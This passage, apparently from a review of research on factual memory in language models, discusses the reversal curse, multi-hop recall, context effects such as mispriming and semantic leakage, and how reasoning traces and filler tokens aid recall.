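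The claim that a model stores redundant copies of a fact has to rule something out, because any system that answers correctly must contain the information in some form. One test is to disable part of what supports an answer and then ask the question in several ways. If the model has redundant copies, losing one should weaken the answer to every wording. If each wording instead depended on its own weights, an editor could change the answer to "The capital of France is" while "France is governed from" still produced "Paris". If this happened with many wordings, the model would have separate links to "Paris" and no common item behind them.

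The evidence so far is mixed but leans towards different wordings of a fact drawing on a common item. ROME calculates its new value from one wording, yet the change often carries over to others. In the stricter tests by Yang and colleagues, ROME's accuracy fell from 58.5 per cent on the original questions to 41.1 per cent on paraphrases in Llama 2, and from 69.1 to 57.0 per cent in Llama 3.

Even if different wordings draw on the same stored item, that item might not be separate from other facts. If France's capital and currency are distinct items, some change to the weights should alter the capital in every wording and leave the currency alone. The test should include wordings that the editor did not use, because enough training could install a separate response to each wording. ROME is a poor test because it protects the keys of other subjects but does little to protect other facts about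 the same subject. A better test would let the editor change weights anywhere in the network and explicitly preserve the subject's other facts. If such edits still failed for ordinary, unrelated facts about a subject, calling each fact a distributed item would add nothing to saying that the model knows about the subject.

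## Do the stored links run both ways, and can they be chained?

If every wording of a fact draws on one stored item, a model should be able to answer questions about the fact in either direction. For example, a model that can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother should also be able to name Cruise as her son. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son.

### The reversal curse

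In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that the cause was the order of the words in training. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on sentences about invented people. For thirty of these people the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another thirty the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in thirty wordings. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, which gave the model a chance to learn that such facts hold in either direction.

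The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on new wordings, in per cent.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

(The 50 per cent is partly a matter of scoring, because a description is harder than a name to reproduce word for word.)

A model could score zero and still have a weak link from the description to the name, so the researchers compared the probability of the right name, given the description, with that of a random name from the same set. They found no difference in any of the four sizes of GPT-3 they tested.

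With real people, the failure was partial. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of a thousand celebrities, it succeeded 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the famous child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough to count. GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

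Models can reverse a fact that they read in the prompt. Their failure to reverse facts learned in training therefore concerns what training puts into the weights, and doesn't show that they can't draw the inference.

This is awkward for two simple views. A database with one column for countries and another for capitals can be searched by either column, and in a classical association either idea can bring the other to mind. A defender of the retrieval account can suppose that the model has an index for only one column. An associationist has a harder time, because competing links can explain why "Paris" brings up "France" more readily than the reverse, but not why there was no detectable reverse link for the invented people. A better option for the associationist is to adopt one-way links from a cue to what it predicts, as in Rescorla and Wagner's model of conditioning.

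### Why the links run one way

When a training text reads "A is B", the update makes B more probable after A. The training procedure doesn't require the same update to make A more probable after B, though that would be sensible, so Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic".

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked this out mathematically. In the simplest case, the model is a table of numbers with a row and a column for every word, and the score for word y after word x is the number in row x and column y. Suppose that the model trains on "Paris" following "France". Let η be the learning rate and p(w) the probability the model gave to word w after "France". One step of training then makes these changes:

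- Row "France", column "Paris": add η(1 − p(Paris)).
- Row "France", column of any other word w: subtract ηp(w).
- All other rows, including "Paris": no change.

The score for "France" after "Paris" is in the "Paris" row, so training on this pair never changes it. An observer could still find the reversed answer by looking down the "Paris" column for the largest number, but the model only reads along rows.

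Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above chance in the other. They then trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 invented pairs in both directions and another 60 in only one. The model did no better than guessing when tested on those 60 pairs in the untrained direction.

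The reversal curse suggests that language models don't usually store facts in the simplest geometric form, where the score for a pair is the dot product of two embeddings. That score is the same in either order, so training in one direction should teach the other. But a transformer often has separate vectors for a word as input and as output, with many layers in between, so its memory could be geometric without being symmetric. The path-star experiments could not have shown an asymmetry, because the models in them trained on every edge in both directions.

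Zhu and colleagues point out that a training procedure that treated both orders alike would have its own drawback, because it might teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall". Swapping only the names can also turn a true statement into a false one, so *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines a reversal by the inverse relation, such as "child of" for "parent of".

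### Newer models and other ways of training

Recent models still recall facts better in one direction than the other, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested thirteen models on 2,150 such facts. The answer to a direct question was the entity that came second in the source text, and the answer to a reverse question was the one that came first. Twelve of the thirteen models did worse on reverse questions. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete when given the original passage, it recalled 82.9 per cent in the direct order and 74 per cent in reverse, a gap that shrank to about 2 points when it could reason before answering. The gap is much smaller than for the invented people, presumably because a very large training set states many facts in both orders.

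In multiple-choice questions, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the models did better in reverse. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the link in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. But one-way links would produce the same result, because multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club can start from "Oasis", follow the trained link forwards to the Boardwalk, and find that it matches the question.

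Other training procedures can largely remove the curse. GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero, according to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023). In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved models' performance on reversal tasks by training them on every text twice, once as written and once backwards with names and other chosen phrases kept intact. They argue that adding more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts occur only rarely however much text there is.

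These methods all give the model practice in predicting what came first. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether this practice is why they work. They used two methods. The first, masked language modelling, hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides. The second keeps ordinary next-token training, but puts a copy with a blank in it before each complete sentence. They then repeated both kinds of training without ever hiding the entity that came first. The table gives accuracy on reversed questions in per cent. Ordinary training scored close to zero on all three sets.

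| Invented facts | Masked language modelling | Next-token training with a blanked copy | Either method, first entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Success therefore depended on practice in predicting the first entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether a single record served both directions. They compared the model's MLP activations just before it answered a forward question with those just before it answered the reversed question, and the activations remained far apart. A linear probe could not reliably detect whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. They concluded that the models store a separate entry for each direction.

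Their evidence for two entries is suggestive but limited. The activations were recorded just before the model answers, and the two questions have different answers, so some distance is expected even if the model used one record for both questions earlier. The distances are averages over only twenty facts, and the researchers acknowledge that a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection.

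Another method obtains some reversals without training on reversed facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a hundred invented couples. The training data stated, for example, that Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. The last two statements add no information about who married whom. After this training, the model correctly named the husband's wife for about half of the couples, compared with almost none when it was trained only on the first kind of statement.

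The model apparently learned to treat "Bob" and "Alice's husband" as interchangeable, so that what it had learned about the wife of one also applied to the other. If so, it inferred the reversed fact instead of looking up a second entry. But the effect is fragile. Accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent with single-token names to about 10 per cent with three-token names. When Ma and colleagues replaced "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversal, and in about 60 per cent of cases it answered that the wife of Bob was Bob.

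### Two hops or a direct link

The analysis by Zhu and colleagues also implies that training on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" in separate texts raises the score for B after A and for C after B, but leaves the score for C after A unchanged. Their simplified transformer learned both steps almost perfectly but did no better than guessing when it had to go directly from A to C. Real transformers have many layers, so they could in principle take the first step in one layer and the second in a later one.

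To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital. This is a two-hop question, and Texas is the "bridge entity" that connects the hops. But the model might go directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", because many texts mention both cities. We can't tell from a correct answer which route the model took. The first route uses the result of one query as the subject of the next, as the retrieval account allows, while the second needs only an association between the words of the question and the answer.

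Researchers can make the direct route less likely by leaving out questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could guess the correct answer, the United States, simply because she is American. With such questions removed, models tested in 2024 still did well when the bridge was a country, but very badly when it was a year.

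A more direct test is to change the bridge inside the model, as researchers at Anthropic did in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Dallas prompt. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which learned features of the model's activations influence which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

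An association between Dallas and Austin alone does not easily explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The later part of the network produced the capital of whichever state it received. However, the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the two routes operated side by side.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Khandelwal and Pavlick found both routes across a range of tasks of the form y = g(f(x)). In the Dallas example, x is the city, f finds its state and g finds that state's capital. The researchers could sometimes detect f(x) inside the model on the way to the answer, but at other times the model seemed to go straight from x to y. The route it took had little to do with whether it answered correctly.

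The arrangement of the vectors predicted the route much better. The models tended to take the direct route on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the embedding of any x gives approximately the output vector for y. So a direct route need not be a separately memorized link for each question. It can be a general procedure that works because the facts follow a pattern, much as the models in the path-star task could skip the intermediate points.

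### When the second hop starts too late

A model that correctly answers separate questions about two facts often still fails a question that combines them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here John Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts, and Yoko Ono is the answer. They found that the model identifies the bridge entity in its early layers and only afterwards begins the second hop, from Lennon to his spouse.

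The order of the layers can then cause a failure. Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 to 15 hold most of a model's information about Lennon. They can add this information straight away if the prompt names him. But if the model has to infer his identity and only does so in layer 18, it has already passed those layers and can't go back to them within the same pass.

Biran and colleagues tested this by copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the model ran the layers in between again. For up to 66 per cent of the questions the model had got wrong, at least one transfer produced the right answer. Some of these successes may be luck, because they tried many transfers, but the result suggests that the models often had the necessary facts and reached them too late.

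Lateness may not be the whole explanation. In a review of earlier work, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that higher layers often don't use the bridge even when the model has identified it correctly.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) challenges the idea that models take the hops in order. It measured the earliest layer at which each entity could be decoded from the activations, using questions that the models had answered correctly. For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge appeared at the subject's last token in layer 4.6 on average, and the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt in layer 10.1, which fits Biran and colleagues' account. For four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt in layer 4.2, before any of the three bridges did at that position. A model that had to find each bridge in turn would be unlikely to reach the answer so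 early. It may instead have guessed correctly from associations with the question.

### Combining newly learned facts

Invented facts are the surest way to rule out a direct link, because no text outside the experiment mentions them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. Without writing out the intermediate step, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

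Work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt suggests why. If a model learns through fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, it may be able to say that people in his city speak Japanese, even though it was never trained on that statement. They attribute this to "extractive structures", in which one group of components stores the new fact, a second directs the query to it, and a third turns the output into the implication. They propose that a model builds the second and third groups during its original training, when it encounters a consequence of something it has already learned. If so, facts must come before their consequences in the training data for these groups to form, and their experiments confirmed this prediction.

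On this explanation, the model can chain the new fact about John Doe because it already has the machinery to get from Tokyo to its language. If the city were invented too, its language would be another newly learned fact, and the model might store it in layers that the second hop doesn't reach. Feng and colleagues found that models can learn facts in either early or late layers, and that the location affects which inferences the facts support.

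A model can recall some facts without using them to draw further conclusions in a particular task. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls these facts "inert" and the ones the model does use "active". In one example, a model learns to give the arbitrary answer "crab" for Paris and is then tested on whether it extends this answer to Munich using other facts it knows. The best predictor of success was whether a linear map could read the relevant facts from the model's activations before fine-tuning. This predicted success better than recall of those facts did, even after the researchers controlled for how often the subjects occurred.

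### Two-hop questions in 2026

The largest models can now answer many two-hop questions without written reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested them on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts are likely to mention Tesla and radon together, so a direct association between them would help little. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 and 7 per cent, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

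Smaller models often fail at two hops even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models of up to 8 billion parameters prompts that stated the birth years of three people and matched each of three others to one of them as born in the same year. It then asked when one of the second group was born. Most models did no better than guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50 per cent, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of other text.

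The facts were all in the prompt, so the models' difficulty was in using the result of one lookup in the next. Models can reverse a fact, by contrast, when it is in the prompt, but fail when it is only in the weights. Whether a link can be reversed therefore seems to depend on how training stores it, whereas chaining depends on how much the network can compute in one pass.

### Which failures count against retrieval

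A model can retrieve stored facts even if it can't chain many of them together. If it fails a two-hop question but answers correctly after writing down the intermediate answer, it evidently held both facts and could select each of them. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that long chains of unrelated facts take a great deal of capacity, so even a network built for selection would run into this limit. Failures that occur because the second hop starts too late in the network are also limits on chaining.

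The reversal curse is a bigger problem for the account, but only for a strong version of it. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" and "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" express the same fact. If a model needs a separate entry for each, it stores one-way links from a subject and a relation to an attribute, rather than the fact itself. A defender of the account can accept this and still say that a query selects the right link, but can no longer assume that a model that answers one question about a fact has a stored item it can use to answer all the others.

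Inert facts may further support the same point. A model that retrieves an item should then be able to use it, at least if enough layers remain. A fact that a model could state but never use in any inference would look more like a learned response to a particular kind of question, as the dispositional account holds. Nobody has yet shown that inert facts are like this, because a fact that is inert in one task may be active in another.

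Some of the right answers support the associative account more than the wrong ones do. A model that goes directly from Dallas to Austin gets the capital right without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Errors would support the account if they showed that the model had failed to select the right answer from several associated ones. For example, a model might identify Texas early enough to use it, then answer "Houston" because Houston is strongly associated with Texas. To count such errors, researchers would have to record whether the model was right, which wrong answer it gave, and the layer at which it identified the bridge (here, Texas).

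## How far do the surrounding words change what a model recalls?

A model that answers "Houston" when asked for the capital of Texas is misled by a word the question needs. Researchers can test the associative account harder by adding words the question doesn't need, such as a sentence about Lyon before "The capital of France is". Attention can carry information from these words to every later position, so they can affect the answer at many points.

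The direction of any change in the answer matters as well as its size. If the added words activate associations, they should shift the answer towards things related to them, whereas a mere disturbance could produce any error. A related fact should also make the right answer easier to recall, even without stating it.

### Misleading words

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) took factual sentences that the larger version of BERT completed correctly and put one wrong word in front of each. BERT then completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk" instead of "fly". They called this mispriming, after priming experiments in psychology, in which one stimulus influences the response to the next.

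The table shows how many percentage points BERT's accuracy fell from 100 per cent. The first column of results covers 7,034 facts from T-REx, and the second covers 386 birthplaces.

| Added before "Munich is located in" | T-REx facts | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|
| A random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| The right answer to another question of the same kind ("Somalia?") | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| A wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly ("Prussia?") | 59.9 | 99.5 |
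| The same wrong answer, then twenty neutral sentences | 41.2 | 98.4 |

Plausible answers did much more damage than random words, and most of the effect remained after twenty sentences such as "Good to know." A disturbed query might explain the damage from random words, but it doesn't explain these two results.

The collapse on birthplaces is less impressive than it looks, because BERT named only 386 of 2,937 birthplaces correctly even without a misprime, and some of those answers were probably guesses. For example, it ranked Moscow first and Kiev second as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, which anyone might guess from the name. Misprimes therefore had little stored knowledge to override. By contrast, BERT still described the Quran as a religious text after the misprime "Secular?".

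Many of BERT's errors could come from repeating words in the prompt. The most harmful words in the prompt were all possible answers. Ordinary text repeats words, so a model that has learned to repeat recent ones would make these errors without any association between Prussia and Munich. This is a simpler explanation than Kassner and Schütze's suggestion that BERT mainly matches its input to similar sentences instead of recalling knowledge.

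In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) showed that copying can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". When they added a sentence before the prompt saying that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago, GPT-2 answered "Chicago", although the added sentence is true and consistent with the tower being in Paris. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters gave the same wrong answer only when they repeated the sentence eight times.

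Jiang and colleagues then tested the effect on the false statements that Meng and colleagues had compiled for scoring edits. Putting "Do not think of Guam" before a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, for instance, made the model more likely to rank the false answer above the true one, and repeating the instruction strengthened the effect. Naming the true answer in the instruction instead helped the model answer correctly. For questions about languages, they also replaced the name of the language with the name of a country, such as "France" for "French", so the model could not simply copy the answer from the added words. The country's name still made the related language a more likely answer, whether or not it was correct.

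These models also handled the word "not" poorly. Kassner and Schütze found that BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". But after they trained it to tell true sentences from false ones in an artificial set of facts, it classified every test sentence correctly. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also helped somewhat. A tuned version of Google's Gemma model was not misled by the plain sentence about Chicago, but it was misled when the prompt added that the Chicago River is in Chicago.

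### A memory that counts clues

To explain the effect, Jiang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer. In their artificial language, each word has m yes-or-no features, and words that share most of their features tend to occur together. The network sees L words from the neighbourhood of a hidden word and has to name that word. They proved that it can do this if attention simply averages the context and one matrix links each word to all those that differ from it in exactly one feature. The score of a candidate word t is then

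score(t) = (number of context words that differ from t in exactly one feature) / L

Three features give eight words, from 000 to 111. If the hidden word is 000 and the context consists of 001, 010 and 100, the right answer scores 3/3 and its nearest competitors score 2/3. Adding 110, 101 and 011, which are all neighbours of 111, produces a tie between 000 and 111 at 3/6. A second 011 breaks the tie, and 111 wins by 4/7 to 3/7. All the original clues are still there, but the new ones outnumber them. In the same way, repeating a sentence about Chicago could eventually replace "Paris" as the answer.

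Trained networks came close to this solution. When the researchers replaced the trained matrix with the one from their proof, accuracy did not fall much. When the vectors had too few dimensions to give every word its own direction, training arranged them so that words with more features in common had larger dot products, as in a geometric memory.

Jiang and colleagues call this an associative memory, and the matrix does store key-value pairs. But its key is an average of the whole context, with no separate place for a subject or a relation. Because nothing selects what goes into the query, a device built for retrieval behaves as the associative account predicts.

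The model can't show that large transformers work this way. It ignores word order, so it cannot represent "not", and its vulnerability follows from that design. Attention can also do more than average all the words. In a version of the task where only words sharing one particular feature with the answer were informative, the trained network gave those words more weight. How much the surrounding words affect a real model will depend on how well its many attention layers filter out uninformative words.

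### Leakage without a fact

Context can affect a model's answer even when the model has no fact to recall. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it answered "school bus driver". When the prompt described someone who likes koalas, it gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. They call this effect semantic leakage.

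To measure it, Gonen and colleagues compared each continuation with one from a control prompt that left out the extra detail, such as "His favorite food is". A pair scores 1 if the continuation with the detail is closer in meaning to the added word, 0 if the control is closer, and 0.5 if they tie. The leak rate is the average score, expressed as a percentage, and a model unaffected by the added word would score 50. They tested 13 GPT and Llama models on 109 prompts and found leak rates from 61 to 86 per cent, depending on the model and the measure of similarity.

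The instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than those without this training. On one measure, the leakage rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 69.6 to 78.1 per cent. Llama models also generally leaked more when the researchers made word choice less random. Leakage therefore affects these models' most probable answers, and doesn't come only from random sampling.

Gonen and colleagues define leakage as undue influence, but their score counts any influence. A reader told that a man likes yellow and asked to invent his job might reasonably assume that the detail matters. An idiom's influence is harder to defend when nothing in the story makes the literal meaning relevant. After a woman gave someone the green light for a project, GPT-3.5 made the envelope of his invitation "bright green". After another woman got cold feet before speaking, GPT-4 had her stay at home with a hurt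 ankle.

### Associations against a stated condition

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when someone wants to use a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The short distance suggests walking, and the models don't give enough weight to the purpose of the trip.

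They wrote 500 questions with this structure, starting from Small World of Words, a collection of the associations people give to cue words. Each question offers two actions, and the tempting one violates a condition stated in the question. In one question, a mechanic needs to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the model has to choose between bringing the tractor and walking over without it.

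A second set of 2,925 questions tests knowledge from training. Each question gives a description that fits two scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a theoretical physicist gave a certain lecture and belonged to the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. The table shows error rates in per cent, and guessing would give a rate of 50.

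| Model | Everyday actions | Scientists, less reasoning | Scientists, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2 | 23.9 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.4 | 37.2 | 10.6 |

(Gemini helped to write the questions about scientists, so its score on them may be flattering.)

Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, as in "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" With less reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76 per cent of the pairs, yet it still chose the wrong scientist in 19 per cent of those cases. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky, since random guessing gets two yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time. But when the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4 per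 cent. The models could evidently make the comparison but had difficulty recalling the right facts for it.

All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so a general bias towards famous names doesn't explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suspect that they come from more specific associations, such as those between a scientist and a particular prize or field.

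Hu and colleagues' mathematical explanation is that a common association in training can outweigh the rarer path to the right answer. Their proof assumes that once the prompt has introduced two competing cues, its other words, including the condition that decides the answer, don't change the balance between them. But all four models got most of the questions right, so the condition usually did have an effect. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only behavioural and that they couldn't measure how often each association occurred in training.

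Error rates also measure only how often the association led to a wrong answer. If a tempting cue lowers a model's confidence in the correct answer from 95 to 60 per cent, the model still chooses correctly and counts as unaffected. Comparing the probabilities with and without the cue would show its full influence. If that influence grew with how strongly people make the same association, the case for the associative account would be much stronger.

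### Recall improves when a model reasons first

The words before an answer can also come from the model itself. Reasoning models write a long passage, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. This helps with questions that have several steps, but recalling a single fact, such as the name of a record label, doesn't require step-by-step reasoning.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps with such questions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference must come from how the model uses them. A thousand questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge. Another thousand, from EntityQuestions, asked who makes a product, who wrote a work, who is married to someone, or which label represents a musician.

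The researchers sampled a hundred answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of giving the right answer on each attempt, a hundred attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including it. Pass@k can therefore reveal answers that a model gives only rarely.

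Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gain often grew with k. For Qwen on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled the score in places. Reasoning did more than make already likely answers come up more often. Chaining facts can't explain much of the gain, since about 90 per cent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. There was also no sign that the more complex questions benefited more.

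### Why meaningless text helps

Gekhman and colleagues next replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the length of the original trace. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with the repeated sentence on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions.

To check whether the model did better only because it had more practice at answering in reasoning mode, the researchers kept that mode but included the sentence just once. The long filler did better than the single sentence, so part of the benefit came from the filler's length. They call this the computational buffer effect.

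Each filler token gives the model another vector at every layer, and later positions can read these vectors through attention. This lets the model use filler to work on the question even though the words mean nothing. But filler doesn't give the model more layers to work through in sequence, and because the researchers fixed the filler in advance, a result from a late layer could never return to an early one. Filler therefore couldn't help when the second hop started too late in the network, as writing down the intermediate answer can.

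Longer filler improved performance on SimpleQA-Verified until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, apart from small fluctuations. Performance then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. No length of filler matched real reasoning on pass@k.

The gap on a single attempt is smaller than this suggests. In another part of the study, which left out a few of the questions, ordinary reasoning gave the right answer 27.9 per cent of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 per cent on EntityQuestions. Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy therefore came from filler, together with whatever the change of mode contributed. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more for the rare answers that pass@k picks up.

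The associative account doesn't predict that filler would help. The phrase "Let me think" has no special connection with the year in which a chemist entered a hall of fame. If words only passed on activation, hundreds of copies of an irrelevant sentence should either make no difference or make the useful cues less effective.

### Why related facts help more

Real traces seldom contained a chain of logical steps. More often they listed possible answers, described an imaginary web search or recalled facts on the same topic. Gekhman and colleagues proposed that these related facts make the answer easier to recall, and compared this factual priming to spreading activation.

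They tested the idea as follows:

1. They used a language model to extract the facts from each trace and to remove any that only repeated the question.
2. They removed every statement that linked an answer to the question, whether that was the correct answer or the one the model had given.
3. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of its reasoning trace.
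4. For comparison, they did the same with meaningless text of about the same length.

In both modes, the facts helped considerably more than the meaningless text. The short list of facts recovered most of the pass@k improvement from reasoning, and on EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning trace with the facts worked as well as the full reasoning.

The second step left in facts that mentioned the answer without connecting it to the question, so the researchers also tried a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer. With reasoning off, the remaining facts helped less than before, but still much more than meaningless text.

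One of their examples shows how a list of related facts might help a model recall an answer. Gemini gave a wrong name when it answered directly who the tenth king of Nepal was. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement that he was the tenth and gave the other facts back to the model with reasoning off, and it still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king.

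Related facts may help for reasons other than priming in the psychologist's sense. Nine kings in order are the start of a sequence the model may have memorized, and they also rule out nine wrong answers. The facts in other lists come from traces in which the model had often already settled on an answer. That answer may have influenced which facts the model recalled, so the facts could hint at it even after the filter removed its name. The experiment shows that the content of related facts helps, but activation, inference and such hints could all contribute.

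### False facts and deliberate cues

If a model's own words act as cues, its mistakes should also affect what it recalls. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini with web search to check the facts in each trace. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of the traces without false facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of those with at least one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

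Harder questions might produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. They plotted the accuracy of traces with false facts against the accuracy of those without, and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on one set of questions and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would mean no difference. This supports their interpretation only modestly, because some questions had as few as ten traces of each kind, and random error in the accuracy of the traces without false facts would also pull the slope below 1. False facts might also appear because a trace was already going wrong. Inserting them into good traces would better test whether they cause the wrong answers.

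A correlation is enough for choosing among several traces. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that keeping only traces that contain facts, all of them correct, would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained models to write useful cues. The model receives a question and a few related facts, none of which contains the answer, and adds facts of its own. A second model with fixed weights answers the question from the combined list, and the first model is rewarded if that answer is right.

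This raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 24.4 to 31.3 per cent on three sets of questions that require several facts. When Ying and colleagues trained the model on only one of these sets, its average on four unfamiliar sets also rose, from 27.6 to 33.9 per cent. Using a language model as the judge, they reported that more than 80 per cent of the added facts supplied true connecting information that the context did not imply. When asked directly, the model failed to give more than half of them.

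These results make it unlikely that the models only rearranged what was in the prompt. They are weaker evidence of priming than the filtered lists, because the reward doesn't stop a model from writing the answer into one of the added facts.

### Retrieval also depends on its cue

A defender of retrieval can accept nearly all these experiments. A system that looks things up by an exact address, like a telephone exchange, gives either the right line or a wrong number. A system that looks things up by content responds to whatever the cue resembles. Suppose a linear associative memory holds Paris under the key k₁ and Chicago under k₂, with the keys at right angles and each of length 1. If an irrelevant sentence adds a little of k₂ to the query, the memory returns

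W(k₁ + ak₂) = v₁ + av₂

Here a is the weight of the intruding key, and v₁ and v₂ are the values for Paris and Chicago. If those values are also at right angles and equally long, Paris scores higher than Chicago as long as a is less than 1, but any a above zero reduces its lead. A retrieval system's output can therefore also shift towards an irrelevant word, so context effects alone refute only lookup by an exact address.

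Psychologists have a similar view of human memory. Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson's encoding specificity principle (1973) holds that retrieval succeeds to the extent that the available cues match those present when the memory formed. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (Dinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to language models. An attention head computes a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each position up to that point, and adds up the corresponding values, weighted by how well the keys match. Dinh and colleagues see the query as the retrieval cue, the keys as an index and the values as the content.

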